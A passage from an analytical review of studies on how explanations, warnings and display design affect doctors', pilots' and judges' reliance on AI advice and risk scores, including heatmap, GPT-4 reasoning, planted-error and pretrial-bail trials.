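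## Whether explanations help doctors notice wrong advice

AI Consult gave clinicians in Kenya reasons for its alerts, but nobody compared these with alerts without reasons. The Kenyan studies therefore can't show whether the reasons helped clinicians reject bad advice. Other researchers have tested explanations more directly by giving doctors advice the researchers knew was wrong.

### A model that treated old age as pneumonia

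Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one such experiment in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. Two cases had no AI advice, six included an AI's ratings of the three diagnoses, and one included advice from an imaginary colleague.

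Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmap marked irrelevant areas, such as low-density bone, which is common in old age.

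The clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements without AI. The other figures below add the reported changes to that baseline.

| | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. Showing heatmaps reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice such obviously misplaced highlights and ignore the ratings. The biased models mostly led them to diagnose diseases that the patients didn't have.

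A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how the model used them. A clinician who sees highlighted bones has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age and treating age as a sign of pneumonia. Even then, she knows only that the rating is worthless and still has to judge the lungs herself. Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better than these clinicians did. The experiment was also an online survey, so a wrong answer could not hurt anyone.

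Heatmaps add little even when the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when heatmaps also showed them which parts of the image had influenced those predictions. The second increase could easily be due to chance. Yet the review also covers a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps highly for trust and ease of understanding.

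### Explanations in words

Language models can explain their advice in sentences, which should be easier to judge than coloured patches on an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists and 20 real cases. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not need to plant errors in the advice because GPT-4 had already made some.

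| Format | AI's (first) diagnosis correct | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance.

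Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the full reasoning and about as often with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning led them to follow right advice more often, and the AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists still did better with this format in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when the researchers looked only at cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect.

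The list did badly even though it resembles the way doctors normally weigh up possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list and radiologists only had to choose it. Perhaps the four weaker alternatives made the first diagnosis look stronger.

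Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, despite the differences in accuracy.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Training could help doctors judge AI advice, whatever its format. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants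 consulted ChatGPT.

Reviewers who did not know which advice a physician had received scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with some flawed advice.

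Only half the cases came with flawed advice. If the two groups of physicians did equally well on the other half, the adjusted difference between them on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but some of it probably arose because the other group received correct advice. A physician who spotted every planted error and relied on her own judgement would still tend to score lower than a colleague who had been given the right answer. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

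In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians without a language model scored 74% on similar criteria. Qazi's physicians must have scored about 62% on the flawed cases if they averaged 84.9% on the others. This suggests that the bad advice lowered their scores, but the comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and their cases may have differed in difficulty. Qazi's trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

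*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a warning signal. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI consulted ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

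The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so the signal worked more like a second opinion than an explanation. That may be why it did better than the confidence display in Raees and Papangelis's review. But planted errors probably make this method look better than it is. Other models can easily disagree with a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but they may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the physician would then see a green light next to wrong advice.

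### Doctors who keep their own wrong answer

Doctors can also reject advice that would have corrected them. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images. Each recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI was simulated in most of the experiments and was right about 80% of the time.

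When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time. If they had been right and the AI wrong, they held firm at least four times as often as they gave way. But if they had been wrong and the AI right, they kept their mistake nearly twice as often as they corrected it. Expressed as the two ratios for measuring appropriate reliance, relative self-reliance was above 0.8 and relative AI reliance only a little over a third. (These are estimates from the pooled odds ratios, which differ somewhat between the paper's text and its table.)

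The clinicians' accuracy still rose by a pooled 3.5 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives 2 points. Radiologists reading knee scans accepted the AI's answer in 13% of disagreements and gained about one point. Orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays accepted it in 44% and gained nine points, even though the AI was on average less accurate than they were. AI advice can help clinicians who are more accurate than the AI, provided the AI makes different mistakes.

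Cabitza and colleagues also report that appropriate reliance was 28%, which they classify as poor. This sounds worse than it is, because their measure divides by all cases, including those in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. Most of these count as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence moved in the right direction. The AI contradicted the doctor's first diagnosis in 27% of cases, so a doctor who settled every disagreement correctly, but whose confidence never changed, would score 27% and also rate as poor. Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe the result as "well below chance", but random guessing would not score 50% on this measure.

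### What it costs to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide, often unconsciously, whether checking an AI is worth the effort. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it.

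The researchers tested this with online participants who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It did in the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid, because following a line is much quicker than searching for a route. The researchers had expected a benefit in medium mazes too, so their theory did not predict exactly where explanations would start to help.

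In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easy to check, such as a highlighted route rather than written directions like "left, up, right". It also fell when participants could earn more for correct answers.

An invented example shows how the costs compare. A doctor can diagnose a case herself in 10 minutes and is always right. The AI is wrong in one case in 10, and she would spend 60 minutes to avoid one wrong diagnosis. If she checks an explanation and finds an error, she makes the diagnosis herself. Her average cost per case is then:

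| What she does | Time spent | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the advice | 0 min | 0.1 × 60 = 6 min | 6 min |
| Diagnoses the case herself | 10 min | 0 | 10 min |
| Checks an 8-minute explanation that exposes every error | 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9 min | 0 | 9 min |
| Checks a 3-minute explanation that exposes every error | 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 min | 0 | 4 min |
| Checks a 3-minute explanation that exposes half the errors | 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.5 min | 0.05 × 60 = 3 min | 6.5 min |

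Checking the advice is worthwhile only with the explanation that is both quick to read and reliable. The explanation that exposes half the errors is just as quick to read, but the doctor does better to accept the advice without checking it. Heatmaps probably have this problem, since a doctor can look at one in seconds and still not know whether the patient has pneumonia.

Checking explanations also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in only one case in 50, the doctor loses an average of 1.2 minutes by accepting its advice and 3.2 by using the best explanation. With these figures, even that explanation is worth checking only if the AI is wrong more than 6% of the time. But the 60 minutes is the doctor's own estimate of how bad an error is. The patient would probably want her to use a much higher figure, which would make the explanation worth checking even when the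 AI is wrong less often.

The maze experiments are an unusually favourable test of explanations because anyone who follows a route without crossing a wall has complete proof that the exit is right. Medical explanations can sometimes come close to proof, as when AI Consult objected to metronidazole by citing a stool test that the clinician could look up. But a paragraph arguing for a diagnosis proves little, even if it faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. In *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of airline pilots, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) question how often real decisions meet the conditions that made explanations useful in the mazes.

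### Making people answer first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people often don't engage with explanations unless something makes them think. They tested cognitive forcing, such as asking people for their own answer before showing the AI's, or making them wait for the AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations alone did.

But people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more, so these designs might help a hospital's most reflective doctors more than those most likely to approve advice without reading it. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that cognitive forcing made people follow correct advice less often.

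They see forcing as another way to change how much effort a doctor saves by accepting the AI's answer without thought. If the doctor in the example has to make her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, she has already spent the 10 minutes, so accepting its answer unchecked no longer saves her time. But this also means that the AI saves her no time, and the hospital may have bought it to save time.

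In Cabitza's study, all the clinicians had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and they tended to keep their mistakes. Many clinicians at Penda, who wrote down a diagnosis or treatment before AI Consult commented on it, also tended to keep theirs. In Jabbour's study, clinicians saw the AI's ratings without having to answer first, and the biased ratings misled them. Although the studies differ in many other ways, this suggests that answering first makes doctors who are right less likely to be misled, but also makes those who are wrong less likely to correct themselves.

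Making a diagnosis before seeing an AI's suggestions doesn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists worked in this order and still sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. The paper compares this order with using the AI throughout, but only residents used it throughout, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the order.

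Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first idea, but hardly helped afterwards. Doctors should therefore answer before seeing the AI's suggestion if they are usually right when the two disagree, but if the AI is usually right, answering first may mainly give them a wrong answer to defend.

### When the AI does better alone

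A doctor with an AI can be more accurate than a doctor without one and still be less accurate than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Cabitza and colleagues' pooled figures are newer and concern only medicine, but they compare doctors with and without AI, so they don't show whether doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

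In some experiments, doctors with a language model's help did worse than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six cases each. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 also outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who read its reasoning.

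Newer models have made this problem more common. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis, choice of tests and treatment recommendations among the tasks in which language models reportedly outperform physicians. A physician who reviews a model's work on these tasks improves it only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's lists of diagnoses introduced more errors than they corrected.

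The physician's check may still be useful despite these results. An average score counts a harmless error and a fatal one equally, and doctors may be particularly good at catching the fatal ones. They may also know something about a patient that a written case leaves out. Few of these experiments could detect either advantage, because they gave the doctor and the AI the same information and measured only how many answers were right.

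### Helping before there is a decision to check

Explanations and cognitive forcing both assume that the AI gives a recommendation and the person judges it. Zhang, Feger and colleagues argue that this makes people reason backwards, from the proposed answer to the evidence for it. They tested an alternative with 32 professional airline pilots choosing where to land when something such as a medical emergency kept a flight from reaching its destination.

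Pilots prepare for this long before anything goes wrong, by keeping track of nearby airports and having a second plan. One version of the researchers' system supported that preparation by showing unobtrusive hints during normal flight about possible limitations at surrounding airports, without recommending any. Another appeared only in an emergency and recommended up to three airports, using criteria such as the fuel remaining on arrival. It marked in yellow or red any criterion that an airport barely met or failed. A third version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency, and a fourth showed the same basic information without AI.

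With the continuous hints, pilots thought more about factors that the system did not cover, and they accepted the hints better than recommendations. They also decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. They already knew the situation by the time the recommendations appeared, so they probably had less to check.

Zhang and colleagues predicted that hints would also reduce over-reliance, but they don't list this among their main findings. The results also don't show that hints alone speed up decisions, because the faster decisions came when pilots also had recommendations. The pilots said they valued quick access to information, but that isn't evidence of safer landings. Still, they were experts doing a realistic version of their own job.

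Zhang and colleagues also describe medical systems built on similar ideas. One guides pathologists to parts of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, without revealing whether the AI classified them as cancer. The pathologist can check these small regions quickly and judge them without being swayed by the AI's verdict. The designers set the system to mark even doubtful regions, so that if none of them contains a tumour, the rest of the image is probably clear. But the pathologist then relies on the AI to mark every region that might contain a tumour, so over-reliance could still lead them to miss one.

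A proposed redesign of a sepsis warning system would suggest laboratory tests that reduce uncertainty about how a patient's condition will develop, as well as giving a risk score. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a patient already in hospital may be under observation for hours before a doctor has to decide on treatment. Those hours give the doctor time to prepare, as normal flight does for pilots. An emergency doctor meeting a patient for the first time has no such period, so continuous hints would have less time to help her.

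## Judges given risk scores and language models

Heatmaps and written explanations show doctors only part of how an AI reached its answer. Some American courts use a much simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose whole calculation a judge can do by hand. The PSA is therefore a good test of whether seeing all of a tool's reasoning is enough to improve decisions.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores three risks: that before the case ends, the person will miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent offence. It is a checklist whose developers set the points for each item by analysing past cases. It is far simpler than a language model, but not necessarily less accurate. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands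 of Humans*, cite research in which a rule based only on age and previous missed hearings predicted missed hearings about as well as machine-learning models with 64 inputs.

### A score that anyone can recalculate

The table applies the points listed in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to an invented case. Police have arrested a 22-year-old man for shoplifting while an earlier charge against him is still open. He has one conviction for a misdemeanor (a less serious crime than a felony), missed a court hearing last year, and has never had a jail or prison sentence. In the table, a dash means that the factor doesn't count towards that risk.

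| Factor | The defendant | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current charge is violent and age is 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| Earlier charge still open | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
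| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result on the judge's report | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The judge can see that the open charge contributes three of the seven points for a new arrest. If the court had finished that earlier case before the shoplifting arrest, his new-arrest score would have been 3 instead of 5, even if the court had convicted him of another nonviolent misdemeanor, as long as it had not jailed him. Part of his high score therefore comes from how slowly the court handled that case.

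The judge can also learn facts that the score leaves out. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) bars staff from using anything the defendant tells them. If he missed the hearing because he was in hospital and only he can explain this, his points stay the same. The judge can ask him why he missed it, much as the emergency doctor could ask her patient when the pain began.

The scoring tables don't give a probability. A score of 5 means a higher risk than a score of 4, but the tables don't show what share of people with a 5 are arrested again. Under the three levels of agent transparency, the judge has all of the reasoning, but only a rank for the projected outcome and no information about its uncertainty.

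Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to include all nine factors and all three scores in every report, and forbids them to combine the scores into one. Staff must calculate the scores with software to avoid human error, but judges can still check the arithmetic.

Each court system also has to decide what to do with the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* describes a "release conditions matrix", a local policy that links scores to conditions of release. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula of this kind recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The formula reflected the county's resources and how much risk the county would tolerate. A judge could therefore accept the invented defendant's scores but reject the recommendation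 if she thought the county's policy was too strict.

### Half the judge's cases in Dane County

Dane County introduced the PSA through a randomised trial, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added details, such as whether the defendant had a job or family nearby.

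The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the first analyses cover 1,891 cases from its first year. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
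|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended, judge agreed | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge agreed | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge chose signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Agreement with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Share of defendants given cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and in 69.9% of cases without knowing what it was. The printout therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the high agreement rate is not evidence of heavy reliance. Because of the printout, some defendants received bail and others avoided it, so the overall share given bail hardly changed. Even with the printout, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations to set cash bail.

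PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing at which the PSA score seems to have decided the outcome. The defendant had three open misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the defence for a signature bond. The court official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, ordering a signature bond. If judges mostly use the score to settle close calls, it will change some decisions without improving them much, because either choice is about equally good in those cases.

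### Why a detained person's outcome can't test the score

To find out whether the printout improved decisions, researchers have to count two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses a hearing or gets arrested again. The other is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can see only the first kind in court records.

Suppose ten defendants have the highest possible risk score. The judge detains six and releases four, and police later arrest one of the four. If all ten had been released, anywhere from one to seven might have been arrested, so the court's records would look the same whether the score was excellent or nearly worthless. The arrest rate among the four can't be applied to the other six, because the judge probably released the defendants who seemed safest.

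Many people in Dane County paid their cash bail and went home, but they might have behaved differently if they had only signed a promise. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around it by using the random assignment. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Without the score | With the score |
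|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 200 | 180 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 550 | 570 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Suppose too that 700 people in each group would have avoided a new arrest if everyone had received a signature bond. Without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 550 of them and unnecessarily required cash bail from the other 150. With the score, the judge unnecessarily required it from 130. Nobody knows the true total, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If it were 750, unnecessary bail would fall from 200 to 180, which is still a drop of 20. The score would have prevented 20 errors of each kind, although nobody would know how many remained.

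In Dane County, the printout did not significantly reduce either kind of error, whether the researchers counted missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also found no sign that it made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to override.

The same analysis suggests that following every recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. This is the opposite of what happened in the medical experiments in which a language model did better than the doctors who consulted it. One likely reason is that the judge, unlike most of those doctors, had information the AI lacked, namely the police account and the lawyers' arguments.

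The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* also estimates when the judge should see the risk scores. Considering only new arrests, the best policy was to show them only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. This would have prevented only about one error in 100 cases. Under this policy, the judge would not have seen the scores for the invented shoplifter, who has no violence flag.

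The trial might understate the score's influence because the same judge handled cases with and without it. After seeing enough printouts, a judge could learn that an open charge adds three points and apply the rule from memory in odd-numbered cases, which had no printout. This is easier when the score is transparent. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that it didn't happen, and cite a check by Imai and colleagues that is consistent with that assumption.

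### The final results

The full trial had clearer results. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, like the invented defendant, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. Most of those who missed out on a signature bond received cash bail of $500 or less.

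These changes had no detectable effect on the outcomes that mattered to the county. Police made a new arrest in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. Missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly. In the early data, the score appeared to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but Imai and colleagues presented this only as suggestive.

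Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses as to why. One is that the score may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones very well. Defendants with high risk scores for missing hearings missed them only a little more often than those with low scores. This comparison includes only defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, so the selective labels problem affects it too.

The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after being asked for cash. The other 95% would do the same either way. If so, even a perfectly accurate score, clearly displayed, could have improved the outcome for only about one defendant in 20. Sterz and colleagues' condition of causal power concerns this problem, which is less obvious here than with a button that does nothing, because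 the judge's order took effect but usually didn't change what the defendant did.

No judge saw the score without the factors behind it, so the trial can't show whether openness helped. It does show that a complete, correct account of a system's reasoning is not enough to improve outcomes. Other risk scores have had similar results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research from several fields and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

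### A ticked box in Virginia

Virginia has used a risk score in sentencing since the early 2000s, aiming to keep the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The score applies to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. It depends on age, sex and criminal history, and until a later revision it also depended on employment and marital status.

The judge receives a set of worksheets with the recommended sentence on the cover. Staff tick a box just below it, labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", if the risk score is low enough. The score itself appears on a later page, only as points, with no estimate of how likely the person is to reoffend.

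Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups had almost the same risk, but only those below the cutoff had a tick on the cover sheet. Defendants with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

This comes close to testing a single design feature, and the feature clearly influenced decisions. But Virginia judges must give written reasons for departing from the sentencing guidelines, and the tick also meant that an alternative to jail complied with the guidelines. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they believed it, and others because it saved them from writing a justification.

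Judges still ignored the tick more often than not. Only 44% of the defendants who had it avoided jail or prison, compared with 16% of those who didn't. Stevenson and Doleac looked for patterns in these decisions, comparing people with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence:

- Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 points more likely than older ones to avoid jail or prison.
- Women and unemployed people were also more likely to avoid it.
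- Among defendants without the tick, black defendants were about 3 points less likely to avoid it than white defendants.

If judges had overruled the score because they could spot risks it missed, their departures from it should have matched a better prediction of reoffending. An alternative prediction that used more of the available data showed no such match. This is not conclusive, since a judge may notice things in court that appear in no database. But better risk estimates can't explain leniency towards young people, because young people reoffend more. That leniency fits a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy.

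If these judges were scored for appropriate reliance, a lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old would count as an error. But the judge might agree that he is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a second chance, which means the judge used the score correctly as a prediction and gave more weight to something else. The racial difference is much harder to defend, and counting departures from the scores wouldn't distinguish it from leniency toward young people.

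The researchers also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. The chance of jail or prison for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but in practice it rose by 4. The published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. As judges actually used it, the score led to no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

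A better display for judges might have changed less than expected, because judges seldom choose a sentence alone. Most Virginia felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often negotiate the sentence first, already knowing the risk score. The judge can reject the agreement, but the lawyers may have had the most use for the score.

Judges may also value a score as protection from blame. Many told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone unnecessarily. After Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders, sentences became shorter on average, even though the score could only raise the recommended maximum. The researchers hypothesize that a low score helped judges defend a lenient decision if it went wrong. If so, judges may want a score on file even when it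 gives them no new information.

### What Pennsylvania judges wanted to see

Judges almost entirely ignored a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about the tool, including 15 judges, probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two judges consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed their decision.

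The tool adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, giving a total from 0 to 18. An early version of the display showed the judge the score and how it compared with other people's. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public statements, most of them strongly negative. Critics feared that the tool would worsen racial bias. The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts one at a time.

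Eventually the judge saw only a small text box. It contained "NA" for defendants of medium risk and "Additional Information" for defendants of either low or high risk. The second label meant that the judge should consider ordering a background report. Judges who didn't know that it also applied to low-risk defendants could take it as a warning, and one told Pruss that it might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant was.

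Over half of the judges said they would have preferred different information. They asked for:

- evidence of how different sentences affect reoffending
- an assessment of what the defendant needs as well as the risk
- an account of how the tool reached its result ("Show me the math")
- plain categories such as high, moderate and low.

They didn't agree on the details. One judge wanted to hear only about low-risk defendants and another only about high-risk ones.

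Restaurant planners and clinicians in other studies also asked to see the maths. The Dane County printout showed most of it, but outcomes there did not improve. The evidence about sentences that judges asked for may be more useful. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do, but a judge choosing between prison, probation and treatment needs to know which would make another crime less likely. If Danser and colleagues are right that bail changes the behaviour of only one defendant in 20, Dane County's judges would have learned more from this kind of evidence than from the score.

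Many judges had more basic reasons for ignoring the tool. Some did not know where the result appeared on the sentencing form, which one judge called "the world's least user-friendly form". Another phoned a supervising judge during the interview to ask whether the tool was really in use. All but two had some misconception about the tool. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

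The tool was also meant to influence a decision that judges did not want to change. They had settled habits about when to order a background report, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. A report could take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep that person in jail longer. One judge refused to let someone sit in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

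About half of the judges also worried that a formula ignores the defendant's humanity. But few objected to data in general, and most said they followed the ordinary sentencing guidelines. Even judges who championed other risk tools ignored this one. Pruss contrasts this with fieldwork by the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found that judges and prosecutors were reluctant to use a pretrial score partly because they feared it would limit their discretion and let managers monitor them. Some Pennsylvania judges had similar fears, but most simply didn't find the tool useful.

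Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and those who did were probably more familiar with risk tools than most. Pruss has also campaigned against this kind of technology. However, the commission's own figures support her main finding, because judges ordered background reports no more often after the tool was introduced.

The public statements shaped the tool far more than judges' needs did. An outside audit in 2019 also led to changes, including a higher threshold for the high-risk group, but the auditors didn't consult the people who would use the tool. Pruss collected the judges' wishes after the design was finished, and she describes no redesign based on them. A workshop before the launch might have revealed that judges didn't want help deciding when to order a report. But it would not have settled the conflict between judges, who wanted to see more of the calculation,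 and public critics, who wanted judges to see less of it because they thought it was biased.

### Late feedback and disputed aims

A judge who overrules a risk score is unlikely to hear what happened afterward, and certainly not in time to connect it with something on the screen. Restaurant managers, by contrast, see their mistakes within days. The Dane County researchers waited two years after the last hearing to collect the outcomes, and Virginia counts new felony convictions over three years. Stevenson and Doleac could not evaluate reoffending among sex offenders because most were still in prison when their data ended.

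There is also no agreed definition of a good decision. Imai and colleagues note that some states tell judges to weigh both missed hearings and new crimes, while New York law focused on missed hearings. Even an accurate, clearly explained score for new arrests could therefore be information that a New York judge was not supposed to use.

People who agree on the risks can still disagree about which errors are worse. Suppose one judge's decisions lead to 20 missed hearings and 10 unnecessary bail orders, while a stricter judge's lead to 12 missed hearings and 25 unnecessary bail orders. If both errors count equally, the first judge does better, with 30 errors against 37. If a missed hearing counts three times as much as an unnecessary bail order, the stricter judge does better, with a weighted total of 61 against 70.

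Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore report how their conclusion depends on these weights. For missed hearings, the judge clearly did better than the score alone if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent arrests, the judge did better even if unnecessary bail was only about a third as bad as a violent arrest. Below these weights, the data didn't show clearly which was better, and the score alone didn't clearly do better at any weight the researchers tried. A display that gives only "cash bail" hides the weights that someone in the county has already chosen. Showing the judge those weights could be more useful than showing the points.

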